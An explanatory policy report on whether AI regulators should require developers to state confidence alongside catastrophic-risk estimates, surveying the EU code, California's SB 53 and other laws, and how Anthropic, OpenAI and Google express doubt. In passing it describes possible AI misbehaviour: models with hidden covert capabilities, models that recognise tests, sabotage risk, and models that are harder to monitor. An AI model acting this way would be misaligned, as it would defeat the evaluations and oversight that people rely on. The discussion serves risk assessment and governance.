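# Should AI regulators require developers to state their confidence alongside risk estimates?

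## How does confidence differ from the risk estimate itself?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Around the time they release a model, they report on the catastrophes it might cause. Developers that follow the European Union's code of practice must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, according to a summary by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. They send those reports to the EU's AI Office, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI. Under SB 53, a 2025 California law, companies disclose their evidence and government bodies check it, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Anyone else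 can read the public versions of the reports.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model that acts on aims its makers did not intend, is "low". That word describes the size of the risk, while confidence in the estimate depends on how much evidence supports it and how good that evidence is.

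### One risk, stated five ways

Take an invented claim about a model and a large cyberattack. A developer could put it in any of these forms:

| Form | What the reader learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk verdict | The conclusion, with no sign of how sure its author is | "The risk that this model enables a major cyberattack is low." |
| Risk estimate | How likely the harm is and how severe it would be | "There is about a 1% chance that the model enables an attack costing over $1 billion within a year." |
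| Uncertainty interval | A range that holds the true value with a stated probability | "We are 90% sure that the chance lies between 0.1% and 3%." |
| Confidence level | How well supported the estimate is, whatever its size | "We have low confidence in the 1% figure." |
| Evidence strength | The amount, quality and consistency of the evidence | "The figure comes from two in-house tests and five experts, who disagreed." |

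An interval is the easiest improvement on a single number. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who thinks a model has a 40% chance of producing inaccurate information, and who could instead put the chance between 25% and 50%. This range means the evaluator thinks the event is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin flips, and at most as likely as getting heads in one flip. According to the paper, the evaluator should also describe the knowledge behind the range and how strong that knowledge is.

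Why would anyone need that further part, if the range already shows the doubt? Because somebody had to produce the range, by some method, and the method may be poor. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, separate direct uncertainty, which concerns the fact or number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the underlying evidence. An interval expresses the first and a confidence level mostly the second. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, likewise keeps "likelihood" apart from "confidence", and as Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out, it often applies both to one finding. (Statisticians also call the 90% in a 90% confidence interval a "confidence level", which is a different thing.)

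Evidence strength and confidence are more closely related. Evidence strength depends on factors such as how many tests were run and whether their results agreed, and confidence is a judgment someone makes from that evidence. Two careful people can therefore look at the same tests and have different levels of confidence.

High confidence in a risk estimate does not mean that the risk is low. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes grading how sure outside auditors are of their conclusions, and it allows for an auditor to conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A developer could also have low confidence in a tiny risk estimate. This second case is the awkward one for a regulator, because the small number looks reassuring by itself.

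### Two developers who both say 1%

Suppose two developers each estimate how often attempts to misuse their model cause a particular harm. Both report 1%, but developer A has very little evidence for its estimate and developer B has a great deal.

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to represent what each of them believes. It is a curve over every possible value of an unknown rate, from 0 to 100%, and it is higher where the person thinks the true rate is more likely to be. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, set its shape. Someone with a Beta(*a*, *b*) belief knows about as much as someone who has seen *a* trials end in harm and *b* end without harm. The risk estimate is the distribution's average, *a* / (*a* + *b*). Each new harmful trial adds one to *a*, and each harmless one adds one to *b*.

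A's belief is Beta(1, 99) and B's is Beta(100, 9900). Both average 1% (1/100 and 100/10,000), but B's belief is concentrated much more tightly around that average.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(100, 9900) |
| Risk estimate | 1% | 1% |
| 95th percentile | about 3.0% | about 1.2% |
| Chance that the true rate is above 2% | about 14% | practically zero |
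| Estimate after one new trial, with harm | about 2.0% | about 1.01% |
| Estimate after 100 new trials, none with harm | 0.5% | 0.99% |

The 95th percentile is the rate that the developer thinks the true rate has only a 5% chance of exceeding. A's is three times its estimate of 1%, while B's is only 1.2%. If one more trial goes badly, A's estimate roughly doubles, from 1/100 to 2/101, while B's barely changes, from 100/10,000 to 101/10,001. B's estimate is more resilient. The *Credal resilience* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines resilience as the degree to which a probability would stay the same when new evidence arrives.

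Hill (2019) traces the distinction between confidence and probability to the economist John Maynard Keynes and illustrates it with two urns of black and white balls. An observer has drawn twice from the first urn and seen one black ball, and has drawn a million times from the second and seen black half the time. One half is a reasonable probability of black on the next draw from either urn, but the evidence about the second urn has more weight, Keynes's term for the amount of evidence, whichever way it points.

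A's curve suggests that the true rate is probably below 1%, with about a 63% chance, but a long thin tail of high values pulls the average up to 1%. Bad news would double A's estimate, but A expects it only one time in a hundred. The other ninety-nine times, the estimate falls to 0.99%, and the two possibilities average out at exactly 1%. A and B therefore face the same chance of harm on the next trial. Whether a regulator should treat them differently is a separate question about decisions.

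The 1% figures had to be made up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the published frameworks of 12 developers and found that none gave probability or severity scores for the risks it identified. Developers also have no record of repeated trials from which to calculate the probability of a catastrophe, so they argue from indirect evidence such as model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do.

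Still, something close to the A and B case has occurred in practice. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with the verdict that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It based part of its own confidence on the weeks of public use that had passed without a major incident. A reader who compared only the two verdicts would have missed this disagreement about the evidence.

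A risk rating can also include doubt in a way that is hard for outsiders to see. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". According to its system card, it did so because recent incidents had made it less certain, even though it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. That month Anthropic also rated the risk from AI that greatly speeds up research as "low", but there it stated separately that it was less confident than in earlier reports.

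### When the stated odds are wrong

A or B could still be bad at judging probabilities. Calibration is how closely the probabilities people state match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated developer assigns 10% to each of a hundred separate predictions, about ten should come true. Intervals have a similar test. Dethier gives the version from classical statistics, in which 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time in the long run.

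Calibration is a property of many estimates taken together, so no single risk report can establish it. When the probabilities are small, a useful record takes a long time to build. A developer might estimate a 1% chance for each of 100 independent events, none of which then happens. That outcome would occur about 37% of the time if the true chance were 1% and about 13% of the time if it were 2%, so it is only weak evidence in the developer's favor.

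The reasons for being unsure matter as well, because they call for different remedies. Three tend to run together in discussions of AI risk.

Chance remains even when someone knows the rate perfectly. If 1% of attempts end in harm, no one can know beforehand whether the next one will, however much they study it.

A is less confident than B only because it has less data. A could become as confident by running as many trials as B has.

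Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the test, model or argument behind an estimate is sound. Van der Bles and colleagues illustrate it with a coin that someone has flipped and covered. The probability of heads is one half, or perhaps around 51% if the coin started heads up. But if the person who supplied the coin is a trickster, it may have two heads, in which case the probability of heads is 1. The researchers doubt that confidence in the whole setup can easily be reduced to a number.

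For AI, the worry about the trickster is fairly concrete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that they may recognize tests more often than it believes. Testers can also fail to bring out a model's full ability, a problem called weak elicitation, and the score will then be too low however many times they run the test.

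Suppose developer B admits a 10% chance that its tests were unsound, and that the true rate would be 10% in that case. B's estimate should then be 1.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%), which is well outside the range that B's narrow curve allowed. Running ten thousand trials did not prevent this, because they were all of the same kind.

Ordinary error bars don't cover doubt about whether a test measures the abilities that matter for the risk. Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 161.98 on its index of general capability, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. It computed the interval by refitting the index a hundred times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The interval therefore reflects only how much the score depends on which benchmarks were included. A reader would need a separate statement of confidence about whether benchmarks of this sort track the abilities that matter for catastrophe.

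### The question for regulators

The question is whether regulators should require frontier developers to state how well supported each risk estimate is and, if so, what form these statements should take, who should provide them, and who should see them.

Regulators have a real choice about whether to require confidence statements, since Anthropic's remark about its lower confidence shows that a developer can include one in its own reporting. A requirement would make these statements standard, so readers could compare companies and notice when one left its confidence out. It would not by itself oblige developers to be confident, since they could comply by reporting low confidence.

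Developers can express confidence in forms ranging from a single word on a graded scale to a full probability distribution. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the EU code lets them express estimates as scores, matrices, probability distributions or in other adequate formats, with or without numbers. The same paper lists as an unsolved problem how to present AI risk estimates so that they are useful for decisions and still faithful to the uncertainty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) produced full distributions for nine attack scenarios at several levels of AI capability, and they almost always grew flatter and wider as capability rose.

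The developer knows its model best but also has the most to gain from a reassuring answer, so someone else could make the judgment or add a second one. Outside auditors are the obvious candidates, and they may soon be routine in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire them. It also describes three proposals in Congress for a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. If one passes, that regulator would also read these judgments to make decisions.

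Regulators must also choose whether the statement of confidence is public or seen only by them. Companies have reasons to keep evidence private. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. So a statement of confidence can sometimes be public when the evidence for it cannot, though outsiders then have to take it largely on trust.

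Keeping the doubts private also has drawbacks, and van der Bles and colleagues describe an example from outside AI. In September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as part of its case for war. After the invasion, inspectors found no active weapons programs. An official inquiry, the Butler Review, concluded that nobody had deliberately distorted the dossier. But the secret assessments behind it had contained warnings about the limits of the intelligence, and the published version either omitted those warnings or stated them too weakly.

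## What do current AI laws and codes require developers to say about uncertainty?

Neither the EU's code of practice nor California's SB 53 requires developers to state how confident they are in their estimates of catastrophic risk. Developers that follow the EU code must, however, allow for uncertainty when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and must explain their uncertainty about a few matters, such as how people will use a model. SB 53 has no similar requirements, although its ban on misleading statements may prohibit some overconfident claims.

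### The legal force of the EU code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, a binding law, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are roughly large-scale harms specific to such models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to meet that duty. Independent experts prepared the code, which came out on July 10, 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of the member states, then confirmed that companies could use it to show compliance.

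Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and prove in some other way that it does. Signing makes compliance easier to prove, but under the code's terms adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

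### Estimates without confidence levels

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, using methods that are at least state of the art (safety and security chapter, Measure 3.4). They can give these estimates in words or numbers.

The measure gives examples of acceptable forms for a risk estimate. A developer could use a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical"; describe probability and impact in words, such as "unlikely" and "high"; or pair a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. None of the examples includes a confidence level.

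The range of percentages comes from a risk matrix, a grid whose rows and columns are bands of probability and damage, so it isn't necessarily an uncertainty interval. A developer that places a risk in a 1–5% band need not state how likely the true value is to fall inside it, and the band is equally wide whether the evidence is strong or weak. The code also doesn't tie "unlikely" to any range of probabilities, so one company could use the word for 2% and another for 20%.

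The AI Office, which oversees these developers for the Commission, would have some arguments for demanding a confidence level anyway. The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and practice, and risk scientists already advise evaluators to describe how strong the knowledge behind an estimate is. Measure 7.3 requires developers to report "any information relevant to understanding" the results of their analysis, and it's hard to understand an estimate of "moderate" without knowing what it is based on. The code also directs readers to interpret it in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks.

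However, the code accepts a one-word score as an estimate, and it mentions "uncertainties" in several other measures but not in this one. A company's lawyers would surely point to both. It is probably easier for the AI Office to get a confidence statement by asking for one than to fine a company for leaving it out.

### Where developers must deal with uncertainty

Each signatory must write a framework, its general plan for managing systemic risk, that defines tiers of risk mainly by what a model can do. Under Measure 1.1, the signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a time range or a probability distribution, and it can draw on pooled forecasts from several companies. The signatory must support the estimate with justifications, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

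The code's clearest requirement to state uncertainty about an estimate applies to timing. Companies must describe their uncertainty about when a model will reach a new level of hacking ability, but they don't have to do the same for the chance that the model then contributes to a disaster.

The signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently. Its fourth meeting, on July 17, 2026, dealt partly with model safety and systemic risk management, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Signatories could use the taskforce to agree on a common way to express uncertainty, without rewriting the code.

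Measure 4.1 covers how a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The developer must apply a safety margin, which is a gap between the estimated risk and the acceptable limit to allow for error. The margin must account for uncertainty about the sources of the risk, the assessment of it and the safeguards against it. The code's examples for the assessment are weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

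Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can complete more than 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The model completes 42%. Outside testers later scored the developer's last three models about five points higher than the developer had. The developer also expects users to gain another five points after release by giving the model better tools. Adding both allowances brings the score to 52%, so the developer must apply the stronger safeguards. With only the first allowance, the score would be 47% and the model would not need them.

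The margin therefore gives uncertainty some practical effect, which a confidence statement alone would not do. But it is a poor substitute for a confidence statement, because a ten-point margin could come from a careful study of past errors or from a developer that picked a round number with no idea how wrong it might be. The margin also combines doubts about the tests with doubts about the safeguards, and it depends on how cautious the developer chooses to be.

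The code comes closest to calibration when it mentions past accuracy, but only as an example of what a developer could base its margin on, so a developer could use something else. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their model evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after a model's release, and the AI Office can request them. Over time, the office could compare what developers expected with what their models turned out to do, at least for capabilities.

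Two appendices add narrower duties. Developers must normally have independent outsiders evaluate a model. If a developer searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. If it claims that a new model is about as safe as an older one, it must leave a margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the older model.

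### Reasons, evidence and test quality

Before releasing a model, a signatory must prepare a risk report, which the code calls a Model Report, for the AI Office. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

That list of conditions helps readers judge how resilient the developer's estimate is. For example, a developer might write that its conclusion depends on users being unable to remove the model's safeguards. The reader then knows what would overturn the conclusion, but not how likely that is.

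Measure 7.3 requires developers to explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other products. They must also provide all evaluation results relevant to the risks, describe how they ran and scored each test and elicited the model's capabilities, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An expert at the AI Office could use this material to judge independently how strong the evidence is, but the developer does not have to give its own judgment.

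Samwald and colleagues also require evaluations to have "internal validity", which roughly means that the result is accurate within the test setting. The glossary lists ways to show this, including large enough samples, repeated runs and measures of statistical power, which is the probability that a test will detect a real effect.

If a model has a 10% chance of succeeding at a dangerous task on each attempt, testers who run ten attempts will see no successes about 35% of the time, and they might conclude that the model cannot do the task. With 50 attempts, the chance of missing the ability falls to about 0.5%. A report that gives only the result, "no successes", leaves out this difference in statistical power.

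The glossary gives sample size and power as examples of how a developer may show internal validity, so neither is compulsory in every case. Evaluations must also have "external validity", meaning that the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test, which addresses some of the structural uncertainty about the tests. But both standards apply only to model evaluations. A developer could run excellent tests and still have to guess how the scores translate into a probability of catastrophe, and the code does not require it to state its confidence in that step.

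Under Measure 7.6, a developer that loses confidence in its risk estimate may have to update its report, even if its best guess at the size of the risk has not changed. It must do so if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification, such as developments that cast doubt on the external validity of its tests. For its most capable models on the market, it must generally send an update every six months anyway, with a log of what changed and why.

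The AI Office sees far more of this than the public does. Developers must give it the full risk report by the time they release the model, with redactions only where national security laws require them. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, it must supply an interim version that includes its justification and safety margins but can leave out the evaluation results.

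Developers must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but developers have no explicit duty to include safety margins or uncertainties.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can request information, seek access to a model to evaluate it, require safeguards, request that a company withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover. It prefers to start with a technical discussion with the company and keeps its formal powers for when discussion is not enough. A regulation on how the Commission evaluates models and appoints independent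 experts followed on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission's interests included protection against model theft, outside evaluators' access, companies' responses to outside safety recommendations, and monitoring of use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026). Evaluators' access affects the quality of the evidence, but she did not mention how confident companies are in their conclusions.

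The Commission's later questions were closer to asking about uncertainty. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If they are, developers have reason to be less confident in their risk estimates, whether or not those estimates rise.

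The same newsletter describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. A confidence statement would be another such declaration unless somebody checked it.

### California

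SB 53 requires much less detail. Its main reporting duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, and the most demanding apply to "large frontier developers". Such a company must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which it involved outside evaluators, which may be not at all.

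The section does not require the company to state a probability, a severity or its uncertainty. The company chooses its own methods in its framework and then summarizes what it found. A statement like "our tests did not show a catastrophic level of capability" could satisfy the duty to summarize, even if the result came from one small test.

Companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Internal use matters because developers may use powerful models in their own research before, or instead of, releasing them. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets. The law doesn't require companies to state their confidence in these summaries either.

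Another clause may partly address the same issue. It bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

Suppose a company publishes a risk estimate of "very low" while its internal documents describe the evidence as thin. A court might find the estimate misleading because readers would assume it was well supported. The company could respond that it honestly believed the risk was very low, but the belief would also have to be reasonable, and the internal documents would suggest it wasn't. The ban on misleading statements works against deception and recklessness. Most miscalibrated people are guilty of neither, so a company that sincerely overrates decent evidence would be much harder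 to catch.

It would also presumably apply to confidence statements, since "we have high confidence that the risk is low" is a statement about catastrophic risk. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to leave out "we have high confidence" but accept "we have low confidence", because that makes it harder to accuse the company of overclaiming.

Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and they must keep the unredacted version for five years.

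How much checking stands behind all this? Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. It expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. *Trust but Verify*, the report on SB 53 that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November 2026, is more favorable, but it too concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models. (One of its authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.)

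Carnegie's analysis describes SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad policies, but those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 should ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later decisions. If that is the law's purpose, its failure to address uncertainty is a weakness, because officials who use the summaries to decide what to do next need to know which ones rest on strong evidence.

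Developers' reporting of confidence might improve without a new statute. California law requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The law also encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed best practice. If a standards body recommended a scale for confidence, these developers would have to explain how they approach it but would not have to adopt it.

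### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Hochul thought the bill the legislature first passed imposed broad duties without enough detail. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act much closer to California's SB 53.

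Developers in New York will face a similar ban on materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. Their reports to the state office will be confidential and exempt from public records rules. Companies could therefore report doubts that they would not want to publish.

Unlike California's law, New York's Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules as well as enforce them. The department might be able to specify how companies report uncertainty without new legislation, although any such rule would have to stay within its powers under the Act.

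Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026, follows the same model but adds an outside check. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the law borrows many of its core duties from California and New York. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and regularly send those about internal use to the state's emergency management agency.

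Illinois is the first state to require annual audits of large frontier developers by independent third parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit and framework duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It also has requirements on access for audits and on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

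Audits could tell readers something about confidence, depending on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework can pass a company whose framework has weak tests. Auditors would also have to be asked whether the evidence supports the risk verdict, and how strongly.

### Federal law

No US federal statute imposes comparable reporting duties on frontier developers. Crowell & Moring observed in July that the three states had created essentially a national framework "even without federal action". The White House's year-end deadline for hiring outside auditors is an executive measure.

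A federal executive order of December 11, 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that they think stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A state that added detailed rules on uncertainty might face such a challenge.

In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). If the bill does not pass before the new Congress sits in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

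The table compares the rules as of December 2026. New York and Illinois based their disclosure duties largely on California's, which don't mention uncertainty, so theirs very likely don't either.

| Rule | Estimate required | Uncertainty required | Standard scale | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (voluntary way to comply with the AI Act) | Yes, probability and severity, in words or numbers | Partly: for timelines, expected use and safety margins, but not for the risk estimate itself | None | Independent evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office can also evaluate models |
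| California SB 53 (in force) | No, only summaries of the company's own assessments and their results | None | None | None required; companies report how far they involved outsiders |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Largely as in California | Very likely none, unless the state adds a rule | Very likely none, unless the state adds a rule | Enforcement by the Department of Financial Services |
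| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Largely as in California | Very likely none | Very likely none | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| Federal statute | None | None | None | None |

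## How do developers express confidence now, and what have reviewers found?

The rules let developers decide how to express their confidence, and three leading companies do it differently. Anthropic sometimes states its confidence in words and sometimes raises the risk level to allow for doubt. OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly express doubt by taking precautions, treating a model as more dangerous than they have shown it to be. Anthropic has published the most detail and received the closest outside review. METR, an outside reviewer, has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic about the size of a risk but found fault with its argument for that conclusion.

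### What the written frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), the broadest review of written practice, scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The median score was 17% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes how a company decides how much risk it will accept.

The researchers also calculated that a company copying the best practice in any of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score only 28% in this area. So a regulator couldn't get good risk analysis just by telling every company to copy the leaders. The scores measure documents, though, and a company may do more than it promises in its framework. Frameworks also change, and Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026.

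### Three ways to word a conclusion

Anthropic's risk reports rate the risk that remains after safeguards. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned models was "very low, but not fully negligible". By April 2026 Anthropic was rating the risk "Very low, but higher than for" previous models, and in August it changed the rating to "low". The qualifiers in the first two ratings make up for a scale with too few steps near the bottom. They describe the size of the risk, not how good the evidence is.

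OpenAI's framework sorts models by capability. A "High" model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one could create new ways. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" and reports whether a model has reached them. It sets an alert threshold below each level so that closer testing starts before a model becomes dangerous. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but the company judged that it had not reached the critical level.

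| Developer | What it concludes | How it shows doubt | What would change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | How much risk remains, such as "very low" or "low" | In words ("less confident"), or by raising the risk level | For misalignment, signs that models can act covertly |
| OpenAI | Which capability tier a model belongs to | Treats the model as belonging to the higher tier | Evidence that the model falls short of that tier |
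| Google DeepMind | Whether a model has reached a critical level | An alert threshold below the level | Results from the closer tests that follow an alert |

Anthropic's "low" and OpenAI's "High" can't be compared directly. Anthropic's label describes expected harm with safeguards in place, while OpenAI's describes what a model can do without them, so both labels could be accurate for the same model.

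### When a developer cannot rule something out

Developers say they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability when their evidence neither shows that a model has it nor convincingly shows that the model lacks it. They usually respond by applying the safeguards the model would need if it had the ability.

Anthropic changed its policy in October 2024 to require a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. In May 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections against weapons misuse without having established that the model needed them. That July, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it was. A year later, OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out cyber capabilities at the higher "critical" tier, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release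 stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Low confidence affects these decisions, but the decisions don't show how low it is. Suppose safeguards cost a company $10 million and would prevent an expected $500 million of harm if its model were dangerous. They are worth applying whenever the chance of danger exceeds 2% (10/500). A developer that applies them because it "cannot rule out" the danger might therefore put the chance at 3% or at 70%. A regulator would want to know which, because at 70% it might doubt whether the company should release the model at all.

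The phrase's meaning also depends on how thoroughly the developer tested. A company that ran very few tests, and so can rule out very little, could honestly use the same words as one that ran thousands and still had doubts.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist", a set of questions that OpenAI answered when METR, an outside evaluator, assessed GPT-5 before release. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. OpenAI supplied the facts, and METR judged how much confidence they justified. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026.

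### What Anthropic's own policy asks for

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, took effect on July 8. It commits the company to a risk report every three to six months. Each report must identify the kinds of catastrophe the company considered, present the evidence about each model's abilities and behavior, and discuss how well the safeguards work. Anthropic must also analyze the remaining risk for each kind of catastrophe, then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

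Anthropic intends these reports to be "direct, candid, and informative", but the policy does not call for a confidence level. The closest provisions concern reviewers and past reports.

Outside reviewers must address whether a report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, which amounts to judging the strength of its evidence. But this review is compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The threshold is demanding, requiring either that the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost or that the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation.

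The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can also request an outside review. Without one, the main checks are internal. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the method, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it.

Anthropic must also discuss noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from what its previous report described, and what those differences meant for the level of risk. Over several years, these corrections could help show how well calibrated the company's verdicts were.

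Developers' thresholds change, which makes verdicts harder to compare over time. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in April and July. It said the automated research threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects frontier developers to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed the threshold. If he is right, the written threshold is only a rough guide to what would change a company's mind.

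### The February verdict on automated research

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was "very low". The worry is that such automation could advance weapons, or AI itself, faster than anyone can manage the consequences. In May, METR published a review that found Anthropic's conclusion inadequately supported.

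Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It inferred from this that neither that model nor any weaker one posed much risk of automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of the relevant tests that they no longer showed much about its limits. METR explains that Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff about whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

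METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. Its earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys.

Sample size is the easiest of these problems to quantify. If 17% of a large staff thought the model could do the job, 16 people picked at random would all say no about 5% of the time (0.83 to the 16th power). So even if all 16 said no, a fair number of their colleagues could disagree.

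Anthropic surveyed its staff to learn about the model. A larger survey would show more precisely what staff believed, but those beliefs could still be wrong, because colleagues who use the same tools in the same company can all misjudge the model in the same way.

METR also took significant issue with how Anthropic presented the results, because the company had counted one missing answer as a no. With 15 answers instead of 16, the 17% above becomes about 18%. The error hardly affects the statistics, but it made the summary look more reassuring than it should have.

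As METR pointed out, Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that a model unable to replace researchers could still make them much faster.

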